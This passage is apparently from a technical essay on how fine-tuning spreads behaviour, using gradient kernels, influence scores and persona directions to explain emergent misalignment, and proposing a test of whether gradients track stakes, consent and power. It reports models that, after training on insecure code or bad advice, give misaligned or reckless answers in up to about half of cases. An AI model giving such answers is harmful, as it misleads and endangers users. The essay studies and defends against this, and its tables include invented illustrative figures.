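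Nadaf's model may have been a poor subject for this test. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. The margin can also rise a lot without changing what the model writes. In Nadaf's data it started at an average of about −79 nats, so even after a rise of 40 nats the model strongly preferred the aligned answers on average.

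Other comparisons confirm that margins are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves. In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on bad advice from four domains raised the margin by only 6.3 nats more than training on a matched mixture of harmless data, but 26.9% of the model's answers were misaligned after the bad advice and 1.0% after the harmless data. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured a similar margin, averaged over tokens, in three small models fine-tuned on bad advice. On nine test questions, all three had average margins within about 0.02 of zero, but their rates of misaligned answers ranged from 39% to 51%. They warn that the margin does not directly estimate how often a model will give such answers.

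### Why the two gradient tests differ

Reddy and colleagues found little or no connection between insecure code and harmful answers before fine-tuning. Nadaf found a small but consistent one, though the two measurements differ in several ways.

| | Reddy and colleagues | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen 32B and Mistral 24B | Qwen 14B |
| Main contrast | Insecure and secure code | Insecure and educational code |
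| Parameters used | Last four blocks of layers | About ten billion parameters |
| Training gradient | One example at a time | Signs of the average over 64 examples |
| Compared with | Misaligned answers | Misaligned minus aligned answers |

The choice of control dataset probably isn't the reason. Nadaf also compared insecure code with secure code, and insecure code pushed harder in 84% of clusters.

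Averaging could explain much of the difference for Qwen. Suppose each example's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and insecure examples score 0.2 higher on average. A random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one with probability 0.56, close to what Reddy and colleagues found for Qwen. The average of 64 examples has a standard deviation of 1/8, so the insecure average is higher than the secure average with probability 0.87. Fine-tuning adds up the effects of thousands of examples, so a feature that barely separates individual examples can still have a consistent effect on training.

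Mistral's score before fine-tuning was below 0.5, so averaging over enough examples would clearly favor secure code, which makes the result harder to explain. The score may be low because the measurement lacked aligned answers, which is also why the earlier example with 0.30 and 0.32 gave the wrong order. Or the relevant connection may lie in earlier layers. Nobody has repeated the Mistral measurement with matched answers and all layers, which would test both explanations.

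### A connection that appears during training

If Mistral's result survives those corrections, its starting kernel would predict that secure code makes harmful answers more likely than insecure code does. In the original study, only insecure code caused broad misalignment, so this would be a serious failure for any account based on the starting kernel. It would mean that the connection between insecure code and broad misalignment formed during fine-tuning, and that a developer could not have found it by measuring gradients beforehand.

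The high score after fine-tuning would not show how the misalignment spread, either. Fine-tuning might add the same component to the model's activations on coding requests and on ordinary questions. The activations would then be more similar, and by the product form this can make the gradients more similar too. The gradient similarity would be a result of the change fine-tuning had already made. The similarity GradSafe detected among harmful requests raises a similar problem, because it was strong only in a model that had already learned to refuse them.

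Gradients taken after fine-tuning can still identify which training examples matter. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, 45% of the model's answers to test questions were misaligned. They scored each training example by how similar its gradient was to the gradients of the model's answers, giving misaligned and aligned answers to the same question opposite signs. They also computed scores that correct for the curvature of the loss.

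They then removed examples and trained again. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest curvature-corrected scores lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% raised it to almost 55%, and removing examples at random hardly changed it. Plain gradient similarity worked nearly as well. Since all the examples were bad advice, the scores must have captured something finer than the difference between good and bad advice.

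It is unclear what the gradient scores captured. An AI judge rated the examples for qualities such as harmfulness, subtlety and the vulnerability of the user. Examples with high gradient scores tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by the judge's ratings was less effective than selecting them by gradient. Different models also ranked the examples differently. On car advice, most correlations between models were between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for separate runs of the same model. On career and education advice, some correlations between models were negative. If the scores mainly tracked a moral feature that all the models represent in the same way, Paulo and colleagues should have found closer agreement.

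In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) looked for the relevant words inside such examples. They took models already misaligned by training on bad medical advice and measured how much the finished fine-tuning update raised the probability of each word in the training answers. For a small part of the update, this equals the inner product between the update and the gradient of that word's log probability.

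In Llama 3.1 8B, medical vocabulary made up 2.9% of the tokens but accounted for 0.44% of the total score among the highest-scoring tokens. Words of assurance and generality, such as "completely", "safe" and "usually", made up 5.3% of the tokens and accounted for 12.9% of that total. Unexpected words generally scored higher, which explained most of the pattern in Qwen but did not explain it in Llama.

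Masud and Parvez then trained a small Llama model on the same answers while ignoring the loss on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. The model gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% after normal training and 8.0% when they ignored a random 40% of tokens. The high-scoring tokens also had larger losses, so ignoring them removed more of the training signal than ignoring random tokens did.

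The phrase "completely safe" fits either explanation because it sounds confident but is also reckless when the advice is dangerous. A crossed design could separate the two explanations by combining confident and cautious wording with both good and bad advice.

### Removing a persona from activations and gradients

Nadaf's other experiments tested whether broad misalignment depends on a representation of who is speaking. Nadaf looked for one by having the original model read the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless writer and once after a prompt describing a careful one. The difference in activations therefore came from the description of the writer. The differences in medicine, finance, sports and code lay largely in the same few directions. About 18% of this shared structure overlapped with directions that Nadaf had found by the same method for writing style.

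Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing these directions from its activations at three layers. The rate of misaligned answers to other questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the main persona direction to the model without fine-tuning it made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned, while nearly all answers remained coherent.

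The intervention also stopped the model from learning to give reckless financial advice, which it otherwise gave in 90% of the relevant answers, so it may have removed the model's ability to represent a reckless adviser at all. The random directions were an imperfect control because the model probably uses them much less.

Removing the same directions from the weight gradients had no comparable effect. With the removal, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. When Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient along these directions, the rate was 11.5%. These runs trained only the two kinds of weight matrix that write a layer's results back into the main stream of activations, while the activation experiment trained seven kinds, so each result has to be compared with its own control.

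The two removals may differ because a gradient is a product of the incoming activations and the error signal. Nadaf's gradient filter prevented the trained matrices from writing along the persona directions, but later layers still received the persona in their activations and could learn to respond to it. Two examples can therefore have similar gradients because both involve a reckless speaker, even if the resulting update does not point along the directions that represent such a speaker. If we look for a moral concept only in the direction of the update, we could miss its role in the kernel.

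In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) ranked training examples by their influence on misalignment. Rankings based on gradients agreed more with each other than with rankings based on directions in the activations.

Nadaf extracted the persona directions from an instruction-tuned model, so they could come from pretraining or from the training that made it an assistant. The persona directions overlap substantially with the direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, but removing that overlap did not change the main result. The concept reading requires that pretraining alone produced the persona directions, and extracting them from the base model would show whether it did.

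## Building a test for stakes, consent and power

No published study appears to have measured gradient similarity while varying stakes, consent or power. Paulo and colleagues came closest, but they used an AI judge to rate potential harm and user vulnerability in existing examples instead of varying these features. The company with the file assistant would have to run its own test, and research on activations is the best guide to designing one.

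### Moral features in activations

Information about stakes is easy to find in activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used synthetic data to train probes to recognize texts that could lead to significant harm. The probes were small classifiers that took activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B as input. On six varied datasets, including medical notes and prompts written to provoke harmful answers, a high-stakes text scored higher than a low-stakes one more than 91% of the time on average.

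The probes relied partly on single words, though. One classified a harmless question about carrying a food order through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and the classification flipped when the researchers deleted "emergency". A phrase like "responsible money laundering" could also make a harmful prompt look harmless.

Activations seem to contain less information about degrees of seriousness. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested whether activations preserve the order in which people rank examples of a moral category by how typical they are. For instance, people rank a killing as a more typical harm than a slap. Activations preserved this order only modestly, though better for vices than for virtues.

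Nobody seems to have studied consent or power separately. The closest work uses moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for each foundation by taking a model's average activations on short scenarios about that foundation and subtracting its average activations on the other scenarios. In 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, these directions helped separate Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. The structure was already present in base models, and adding a direction to the activations shifted the models' moral answers.

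*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) added a sixth foundation, liberty and oppression, which is the closest to power. The directions for the six foundations had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. Scenarios about oppression may therefore resemble one another partly because they all involve morality, so a test of power needs to include other moral features as a comparison.

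### Moral content or the word "morally"

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) shows how easily a researcher can mistake something else for a moral feature. It starts from prompts like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model completes with a word such as "justified" or "wrong". These prompts have moral content, require a judgment of someone's conduct, and contain the word "morally", so a part of the model that affects the answer could be responding to any of the three.

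To separate them, Liga, Yu and Magnini wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three tokens. In one moral pair, someone either comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs differ by a non-moral standard, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip) or etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party). A third group contains neutral descriptions of things such as a harvest. The researchers gave every phrase to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, once followed by "is morally" and once followed by just "is".

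They had already found the ten attention heads in each model that seemed most specific to moral answers. (Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens.) On the new pairs, these heads contributed to every kind of judgment. When the prompt contained "morally", their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (a ratio of 0.90).

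Other components mostly detected the word "morally" itself. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many separate features, to find features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts. When a phrase about a neutral subject, such as a harvest, ended in "is morally", these features were 70% to 99% as active as they were for moral phrases. They were almost inactive when a moral phrase ended in "is".

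The models could still tell the standards apart. In 81% to 92% of cases, when the prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard human annotators had chosen. A gradient test that compared moral scenarios only with neutral ones could go wrong in the same ways, by detecting a cue word or a general habit of evaluation.

### Why a readable feature can carry little weight

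A probe can use a single direction in the activations, so it can detect a feature that barely affects their inner product, which sums over every direction. Suppose a model's activations contain a topic component of length 10 and a stakes component of +1 or −1. A probe that uses only the stakes component separates the two levels perfectly. But two scenarios on the same topic have an inner product of 100 + 1 = 101 if their stakes match and 100 − 1 = 99 if they don't, a difference of about 2%.

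The error signals, the other factor in gradient similarity, can also depend on stakes, for instance if the model is much less likely to ask in one scenario than in another.

Liga and colleagues found a real feature that is easy to read but has little effect. A classifier could identify which of five standards a phrase involved with 83% accuracy from the output of the ten attention heads, and equally well from that of ten random heads. But when the researchers removed the direction that carries this information in eight models, moral judgments became only 2% to 11% weaker in seven of them.

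In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared directions built from activations with directions built from gradients. They studied 15 features, such as the gender of a pronoun and the language of a text, in ten models with up to 9 billion parameters. Directions from activations were best at detecting a feature, and directions from gradients were best at changing the model's next word. Features that were easy to detect were not always easy to change.

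Their gradients came from two possible next words in the same context, such as "he" and "she", so the contrast was in the answer. Stakes, consent and power are features of the situation, and they could contribute much more or much less to the gradients.

### Defining the features and writing the scenarios

A test starts with definitions that annotators can apply without knowing what the researcher expects. These would do for the file and medication cases:

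- Stakes: how large and how permanent the loss would be if the assistant went ahead and was wrong.
- Consent: whether the person who would bear the consequences has agreed to the action, freely and knowing what it involves.
- Power: whether one person in the scenario can impose serious costs on the other, who cannot easily refuse or retaliate.

Liga and colleagues asked five annotators to rate 242 pairs without telling them each pair's category. They kept the 227 pairs where at least four annotators chose the intended version as better and identified the intended kind of standard, and where the moral ratings were suitably high or low. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate stakes from 1 to 10 and dropped everything between 4 and 7. Annotators should rate every scenario on stakes, consent and power, because an edit that raises the stakes may also suggest that somebody would object.

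The next step is to write contrast pairs. Swapping two words is a convenient way to do this:

- Stakes: "The folder to delete holds the only copy of the accounts, and the folder to keep is empty." The low-stakes version swaps "delete" and "keep".
- Consent: "The patient has approved the new schedule, and the pharmacist has seen it." The version without consent swaps "patient" and "pharmacist".
- Power: "The manager wants to read the intern's messages." The other version swaps "manager" and "intern".

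Both versions of each pair have the same length and contain exactly the same words, so no cue word can reveal the answer. Swaps will sound unnatural in some scenarios. Where the wording has to change, a researcher can check that the rest of the scenario has stayed the same. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) did this for rewritten moral dilemmas by comparing text embeddings. The average similarity was 0.90 between a rewritten dilemma and its original, and 0.27 between randomly matched texts.

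The test also needs a control feature that has no moral relevance but takes the same grammatical form as the features being tested. For example, the folder to delete might have a blue icon and the folder to keep a grey one, or the reverse. If matching icon colors raises gradient similarity by 0.03, a stakes effect of the same size is not evidence that gradients track stakes. Etiquette is a stricter control. If matching on etiquette raises similarity as much as matching on consent, the gradients may reflect evaluation in general rather than consent specifically.

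A researcher then crosses each feature with topic and answer format, so that high and low stakes are equally common in every combination. Format matters most because it strongly affected similarity in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The formats could be a sentence, a letter and a JSON command.

### From responses to an estimate

Within each format, the researcher uses the same response for every scenario or, preferably, the same pair of responses, one in which the model asks and one in which it acts. With a pair, the researcher takes the gradient of the difference between the two log probabilities, as in the matched-answer margin.

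The researcher computes one gradient per scenario at the checkpoint where fine-tuning would start. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a gradient takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 720 of them would need about 10 terabytes. The random projection that Kim and colleagues used reduces each gradient to 16,384 numbers but adds a random error of about 1/√16,384 ≈ 0.008 to each cosine. Projecting each layer separately would also let the researcher check whether the middle layers group scenarios differently from the last ones.

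A regression then estimates how much each shared feature contributes to the similarity of a pair:

similarity = b₀ + b₁ · (same stakes) + b₂ · (same topic) + b₃ · (same format) + b₄ · (difference in length) + b₅ · (word overlap)

The terms for stakes, topic and format are each 1 if the two scenarios match on that feature and 0 if they don't. The coefficient b₁ is the average gain in similarity from matching stakes, with the other terms held fixed. Consent, power and the placebo each have a similar term, either in their own set of scenarios or in a larger design that crosses them all.

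A test of stakes alone could use 2 levels of stakes, 6 topics, 3 formats and 20 scenarios for each combination, which gives 2 × 6 × 3 × 20 = 720 scenarios and 720 × 719 / 2 = 258,840 pairs. If each topic's 20 situations appear at both levels and in all three formats, there are only 120 different situations, each in six versions. Versions of the same situation have nearly the same text, so the researcher should leave out the 15 × 120 = 1,800 pairs that compare them.

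The large number of pairs makes the test look more precise than it is. Each scenario appears in 719 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. If the similarities have a standard deviation of 0.1, a formula that treats the pairs as independent gives b₁ a standard error of about 0.0004, so even an effect of 0.002 would look highly significant.

A permutation test avoids this by shuffling whole situations. The researcher flips a coin for each of the 120 situations to decide whether to swap its "high" and "low" labels in all three formats, then estimates b₁ again. After several thousand rounds, a real effect should be larger than nearly all the shuffled ones. The spread of the shuffled effects also shows how small an effect the test could have detected.

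### Comparing checkpoints

The last step is to repeat everything on a base model and on the safety-trained model built from it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives a reason to expect different results from the two models. In OLMo-3 7B, the directions representing moral content had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. The direction that controls refusal had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so later training largely created it. In the safety-trained model, refusal depended on harm and hardly at all on other moral content.

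Refusal in OLMo-3 depends mainly on harm, so an effect of stakes that appears only in the safety-trained model could come from refusal training. An effect of consent would be harder to explain that way. Llama-3.1-8B would be a worse choice for this comparison because its refusals depended on broader moral content.

Model size may matter too. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) compared the gradients of web texts with those of rewritten versions that had the same meaning, such as translations. The gradients were more similar in more capable models. A negative result in a model with a billion parameters would therefore be weak evidence about a much larger one.

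### Invented results and what can distort them

Suppose the averages for the 720 scenarios come out as follows:

| | Same stakes | Different stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Different topic | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Matching topics adds 0.33 when the stakes match and 0.32 when they differ, an average of 0.325. Matching stakes adds 0.06 within a topic and 0.05 between topics, an average of 0.055. The regression would give about 0.052 for matching stakes, because far more pairs are from different topics.

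Topic has about six times as much effect as stakes, but an effect of 0.055 could still matter a great deal. By the same calculation as for the invented kernel, fine-tuning on 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes examples about files, with targets of +1 and −1, would give a prediction of about 0.70 for a high-stakes case in a new topic. The habit transfers to medication because of the 0.05 between topics, so a study that measured only pairs within a topic would miss the number the company needs.

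Three common mistakes would each make the effect of stakes look larger:

| Design | Same topic and stakes | Same topic only | Same stakes only | Neither | Stakes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.055 |
| Cue word in high-stakes texts | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.075 |
| Longer high-stakes texts | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.085 |
| Refusals for high stakes only | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.26 | 0.355 |

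In the row for cue words, every high-stakes scenario contains the word "urgent", no low-stakes scenario does, and sharing the word adds 0.04 to a pair's similarity. About half of the pairs with matching stakes are two high-stakes scenarios, so the averages for matching stakes rise by 0.02. The regression's term for word overlap would barely correct this, because one shared word in a sixty-word text hardly changes the overlap.

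The first examples that McKenzie and colleagues got from GPT-4o relied too much on particular words. They trained a classifier whose only input was which words a text contained, and used it to remove examples dominated by words like "minor" or "trivial". Their final data still had some of these cues. The phrase "minor wound", for instance, sometimes lowered a probe's score even when the situation was serious.

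The row for length covers the case where texts of similar length gain 0.03 and all the high-stakes texts are longer. Every pair with matching stakes then matches in length too, so the regression cannot separate the effect of stakes from the effect of length. To separate them, it would need some low-stakes texts that are as long as the high-stakes ones.

Gradients can also differ in length, which affects inner products but not cosines. Suppose the cosine is 0.39 for every pair within a topic, whatever the stakes, but high-stakes scenarios have gradients of length 2 and low-stakes ones have gradients of length 1. The inner product is then 4 × 0.39 = 1.56 for two high-stakes scenarios, 0.39 for two low-stakes ones and 0.78 for a mixed pair. Pairs with matching stakes average 0.975, so matching appears to add 0.195. A researcher should report both measures, since fine-tuning depends on the inner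 product.

Refusals cause by far the largest distortion. The last row assumes that the researcher gives high-stakes scenarios a refusal and low-stakes scenarios a helpful answer, and that two scenarios with different responses are less similar by 0.30. Only pairs with different stakes lose this 0.30, so stakes seem to matter more than topic. Matching stakes would seem to add 0.30 even if the gradients contained no information about stakes.

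### Searching without naming a feature first

The regression can find only the features that the researcher has labeled. Lin's method instead extracts the strongest patterns from the gradient kernel and then compares them with known features. These patterns are the kernel's eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a list with one number per example, and multiplying the kernel by it returns the same list scaled by a constant, its eigenvalue. Examples with similar numbers belong together in that pattern, and a large eigenvalue means the pattern accounts for much of the kernel.

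Lin first applied this to a small network that adds numbers on a clock with 29 hours. Researchers already knew that such a network solves the task with waves of different frequencies. The two largest groups of eigenvalues contained 56 patterns each. The first group matched the waves for the two input numbers, and the second matched the waves for their sum and difference. In one comparison, the overlap was 27.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random patterns. The first match was present before training, while the second developed as the network learned to solve problems it had not seen.

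For the language model Gemma-3-270M, Lin used 1,024 short passages from simple stories and the kernel's 25 strongest patterns at each layer. Lin chose the best pattern for each grammatical feature using half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The best pattern for nouns distinguished them from other words with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. For 13 of 14 features, the kernel's patterns did better than the directions along which the model's activations varied most.

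All of these features concern the next word, such as whether it is a noun or a past-tense verb. They are therefore properties of the answer and fit the surface reading quite well. Lin also used only one weight matrix per layer and did not test whether changing the model along these patterns would change its behavior.

The method could still be useful for stakes, as the invented averages show. A pattern with +1 for every high-stakes scenario and −1 for every low-stakes one has an eigenvalue of about 18.6. For a high-stakes scenario, the 120 scenarios on the same topic contribute 60 × (0.42 − 0.36) = 3.6 to this total, and the 600 on other topics contribute 300 × (0.09 − 0.04) = 15. A pattern that contrasts files with medication has a larger eigenvalue of 60 × (0.42 + 0.36 − 0.09 − 0.04) = 39.

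Stakes have only a sixth of the effect that topic has on similarity, but their eigenvalue is almost half that of a topic contrast because the stakes pattern runs through all 720 scenarios. A feature that looks negligible in a table of similarities can therefore stand out clearly among the eigenvectors. The word "urgent" would stand out in the same way, so a researcher who finds such a pattern still has to vary the possible causes separately.

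In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) looked for patterns in the gradients of a larger model, Gemma-3 4B, on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples. Rosser corrected the gradients for curvature and split them into 500 components, each shared by only some of the examples. The most consistent components matched kinds of task, such as short factual questions, grammar correction and yes-or-no answers, rather than subjects like science or history. Bulleted and numbered lists had separate components.

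Two components represented the model's habit of asking for input ("Please provide the input") when an instruction refers to a missing text. Shifting the parameters along one of them reduced such replies from 50% to 0% on a set of test questions. The company wants to teach a similar habit, but one that depends on what could go wrong rather than on missing text. Rosser's examples did not vary stakes systematically, so the search was unlikely to find a component for stakes. Running it on the 720 scenarios might find one.

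## Checking whether similarity predicts what fine-tuning changes

Suppose the company runs this test and finds that matching stakes adds 0.055 to gradient similarity. That number describes the model before fine-tuning. It predicts the result of fine-tuning only if the gradient features stay roughly the same throughout, and someone still has to compare the prediction with the fine-tuned models. Researchers have tested whether gradient features stay stable and whether such predictions match the trained models, but seldom for stakes or consent.

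### How long the starting kernel stays accurate

Malladi and colleagues ran an early check on language models, using 14 tasks to compare ordinary fine-tuning with a method that keeps the pretrained model's gradient features fixed and learns only how much weight to give each training example. This fixed-kernel method did well only when the researchers turned a task into a fill-in-the-blank sentence. To classify a review, for instance, a model can read the review followed by "It was" and a blank, and choose between "great" and "terrible". The method did poorly when they attached a new output layer to the model instead. When it did well on a fill-in-the-blank task, it could often describe the course of ordinary fine-tuning too.

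In their explanation, a model that can already fill in the blank makes small errors, so its parameters have to move only a little and its gradient features barely change, whereas a new output layer starts with large errors. By the same reasoning, the kernel should give better predictions for an assistant that already asks half the time before deleting files than for one that almost never asks.

Malladi and colleagues also cite a proof that no kernel can describe the later part of training with Adam when each update averages over many examples.

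*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* tracked how the kernel changed during fine-tuning. It fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B to classify the sentiment of financial texts, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. The cosine between the starting kernel and the kernel at later steps, each treated as a long list of numbers, stayed above 0.99, although the numbers grew or shrank. A change in overall size does little harm to the prediction, because doubling every entry in the kernel only makes training go twice as fast.

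A cosine of 0.99 does not rule out the changes that matter here. The paper proves that if the cosine is at least 1 − ε, training departs from the starting kernel's prediction at any moment by at most √(2ε)/(1 − ε) of the kernel's full size, or about 14% for ε = 0.01. In the invented kernel, where sharing a topic adds 0.8 and stakes add or subtract 0.05, the entire stakes component is smaller than that, at about 9% of the kernel's size if there are two equally common topics and many examples.

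The four kinds of pair in that kernel have similarities of 0.85, 0.75, 0.05 and −0.05. If fine-tuning removed the stakes component, they would become 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, and the cosine between the old and new tables would be 0.996. The model would no longer extend its habit of asking to new topics based on stakes, but the cosine would still be close to 1.

Developers can make the kernel prediction more reliable by holding the parameters near their starting point. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the starting parameters, and proves for a squared loss that

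distance moved ≤ 2 · L · E · (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ

E is the size of the initial errors, t is the training time, and L is an upper bound on how fast the outputs can change as the parameters move. With λ = 0.1, the last factor is 6.3 at time 10 and never exceeds 10. Without a penalty, this factor equals t, so it keeps growing as training continues.

The paper also bounds the gap between the fine-tuned model and its kernel approximation. The bound grows with training time even with the penalty, and a very strong penalty can hurt performance on the task. So developers can use the penalty to keep fine-tuning close to the kernel regime, but the result does not show that fine-tuning stays close without it.

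### When training builds new features

The kernel account fails mainly through feature learning, in which training changes the gradient features themselves. A model with three parameters is enough to show how. Let its score for asking first be

f = v · (u₁c + u₂t)

where c is 1 if the affected person has not consented and t is 1 if the topic is files. The file case has c = t = 1, and the medication case has c = 1 and t = 0. At the start, v = 0, u₁ = 0 and u₂ = 1, so the model has an internal signal for files but none for consent, and neither signal affects the score.

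The derivatives with respect to v, u₁ and u₂ are (1, 0, 0) for the file case and (0, 0, 0) for the medication case. Their inner product is 0, so the starting kernel predicts that training on files will never change the medication score.

We now train on the file case with a target of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. The first step raises v to 0.5. The file score rises to 0.5 and the medication score stays at 0, as predicted. But the derivatives are now (1, 0.5, 0.5) for files and (0, 0.5, 0) for medication, with an inner product of 0.25. The second step raises v to 0.75, u₁ to 0.125 and u₂ to 1.125, which gives a score of 0.94 for files and 0.09 for medication. Training on files has created a connection from consent to asking.

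In this example, the surprise is welcome. In a larger model, feature learning could just as well strengthen a connection from topic or format, and the model would then apply the habit in fewer of the right cases than the starting kernel predicted.

Some theorists think that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is especially prone to feature learning. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, studied a simplified form of attention, the operation that combines information from different parts of the input. The kernel of many networks that start from random parameters becomes fixed as the networks get wider. Simplified attention cubes the table of inner products among the inputs, which also cubes the ratio between the strongest and weakest patterns in the data. The width needed to approach a fixed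 kernel grows with the sixth power of the original ratio. By their calculation, the required width exceeds 10²⁴ units for a standard handwritten-digit dataset and 10²⁹ for a dataset of small photographs.

When the training images were altered slightly and their effects on the network recalculated, images switched from helpful to harmful 2 to 9 times as often in a network with simplified attention as in an ordinary one.

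Minoza and colleagues' result is compatible with the cosine of 0.99 because it concerns a different kernel. They compared networks trained from random parameters with the kernel of an infinitely wide network. The kernel account of fine-tuning uses the kernel of one trained checkpoint, which exists at any width, and requires only that this kernel change little during fine-tuning. The result does weaken the common argument that language models must be in the kernel regime because they are so large.

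Evidence of drift in a quantity closer to safety comes from Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*. They define a model's safety S as the average score that a judge gives its answers to harmful prompts. For a small change in the parameters,

change in S ≈ ⟨∇S, change in parameters⟩

Their method splits ∇S for each weight matrix into components and keeps the strongest ones. If a step of ordinary task training would lower safety along one of these components, the method shrinks that part of the step. It doesn't change any part that would raise safety. It also takes occasional steps in the direction that should raise S fastest.

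The directions of the strongest components stayed fairly stable for several steps of task training but gradually changed, so the method recomputes them at intervals. In four models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, it reduced the success of attacks by up to 35.5% compared with the original models and improved task performance. First-order predictions about safety therefore seem accurate enough to guide short stretches of training, provided they are updated regularly.

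The drift can occur without feature learning. S depends on which answers the model currently gives, so ∇S can change direction as those answers change, even if the gradient features of every possible answer stay the same. Either cause is a problem for a company that wants to predict the outcome of a whole run from one measurement at the start.

Large or long reinforcement learning runs need a separate check. The model usually trains on answers it has just written, so the training examples change along with the model, and a long run gives the gradient features more time to change. A developer could save checkpoints and repeat the stakes regression on the same 720 scenarios at each one. If the effect of matching stakes falls from 0.055 to 0.01 by the middle of the run, the starting measurement is weak evidence about the second half, even if the cosine between the complete kernels is high.

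### Side effects that fine-tuning cannot avoid

Within the kernel regime, a theorem by Awasthi and colleagues gives a minimum for how much fine-tuning must change elsewhere. They pick a set of other inputs x′ and define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's output on them:

spillover = ½ · average of (f_new(x′) − f_old(x′))²

In the kernel regime, fine-tuning moves the parameters along some combination of the training examples' gradient features. The theorem considers every such combination v of length 1 and asks how strongly a step along v would change the outputs on the other inputs. The tangent-space overlap γ comes from the combination with the smallest effect:

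γ² = smallest average of ⟨∇f(x′), v⟩²

Let r be the length of the list of initial errors on the training examples, and let σ be the most that a parameter change of length 1 can alter that list. If fine-tuning removes the errors, then

spillover ≥ constant · (γ · r / σ)²

To remove errors of size r, the parameters must move a distance of at least r/σ. Each unit of that distance changes the other outputs by at least γ in root mean square, and squaring the product of γ and r/σ gives the bound, γ²r²/σ². Most of the proof shows that this reasoning still holds despite the curvature of a real model, if the errors are small enough.

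In the first example of a training step, K was 200 between the file case and itself and 50 between the file and medication cases, and the error was −0.8. With one training example and one other input, σ² is 200, γ² is 50²/200 = 12.5 and r² is 0.64. The spillover is therefore ½ × 12.5 × 0.64 / 200 = 0.02, which corresponds to a change of 0.2 in the medication score. Calculating the change directly from the kernel gives the same answer, 50/200 × 0.8 = 0.2.

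The theorem squares the changes, so the company cannot use it to predict whether the assistant will ask about medication more or less often. The bound also weakens as the training set grows, because a larger set has more combinations and one of them may have almost no effect elsewhere. A small γ does not guarantee safety, because training might move the parameters along a combination with a much larger effect. The company also cannot tell from γ which features produce the overlap.

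The experiments used a linear model and a small network with one attention layer, and each input was a set of random numbers. In one experiment, the training inputs and the other inputs varied along separate, partly shared or identical directions. Spillover rose with the share of directions in common. In another, both groups had the same center, but the researchers gave the second group up to 80 times the variance. Spillover grew as the second group spread farther out, the opposite of what we would expect if spillover weakened with distance.

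For the linear model, part of this follows from arithmetic. Its gradient features are the inputs themselves, so the same parameter change has a larger effect on larger inputs. Distance between lists of random numbers is also a poor proxy for the difference between a folder of accounts and a hospital record. Awasthi and colleagues say that real language models still need a detailed study.

They also tried penalizing the parameters for moving away from their starting point. The parameters moved much less, but spillover remained large wherever the overlap was large. The linearization result supports using the same kind of penalty to make the kernel's predictions more accurate, but the penalty does not confine the habit to the cases the developer had in mind.

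### Training on one value and testing the others

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) contains the most extensive comparison of predicted and actual changes in moral behavior. The researchers reduced the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models to 66 values. Several resemble the features in the company's problem, including preferring reversible outcomes to irreversible ones, opposing attempts to concentrate power by getting around legal limits, and raising concerns and asking necessary questions before starting a task.

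The researchers fine-tuned four base models, Olmo-3 and Qwen-3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained a model on 5,000 written answers that follow the value. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trained it on 4,000 pairs of answers to favor the one in each pair that follows the value more closely. Public preference data covered only 49 of the 66 values well enough for DPO, so the main comparison uses those 49 for training and all 66 for testing.

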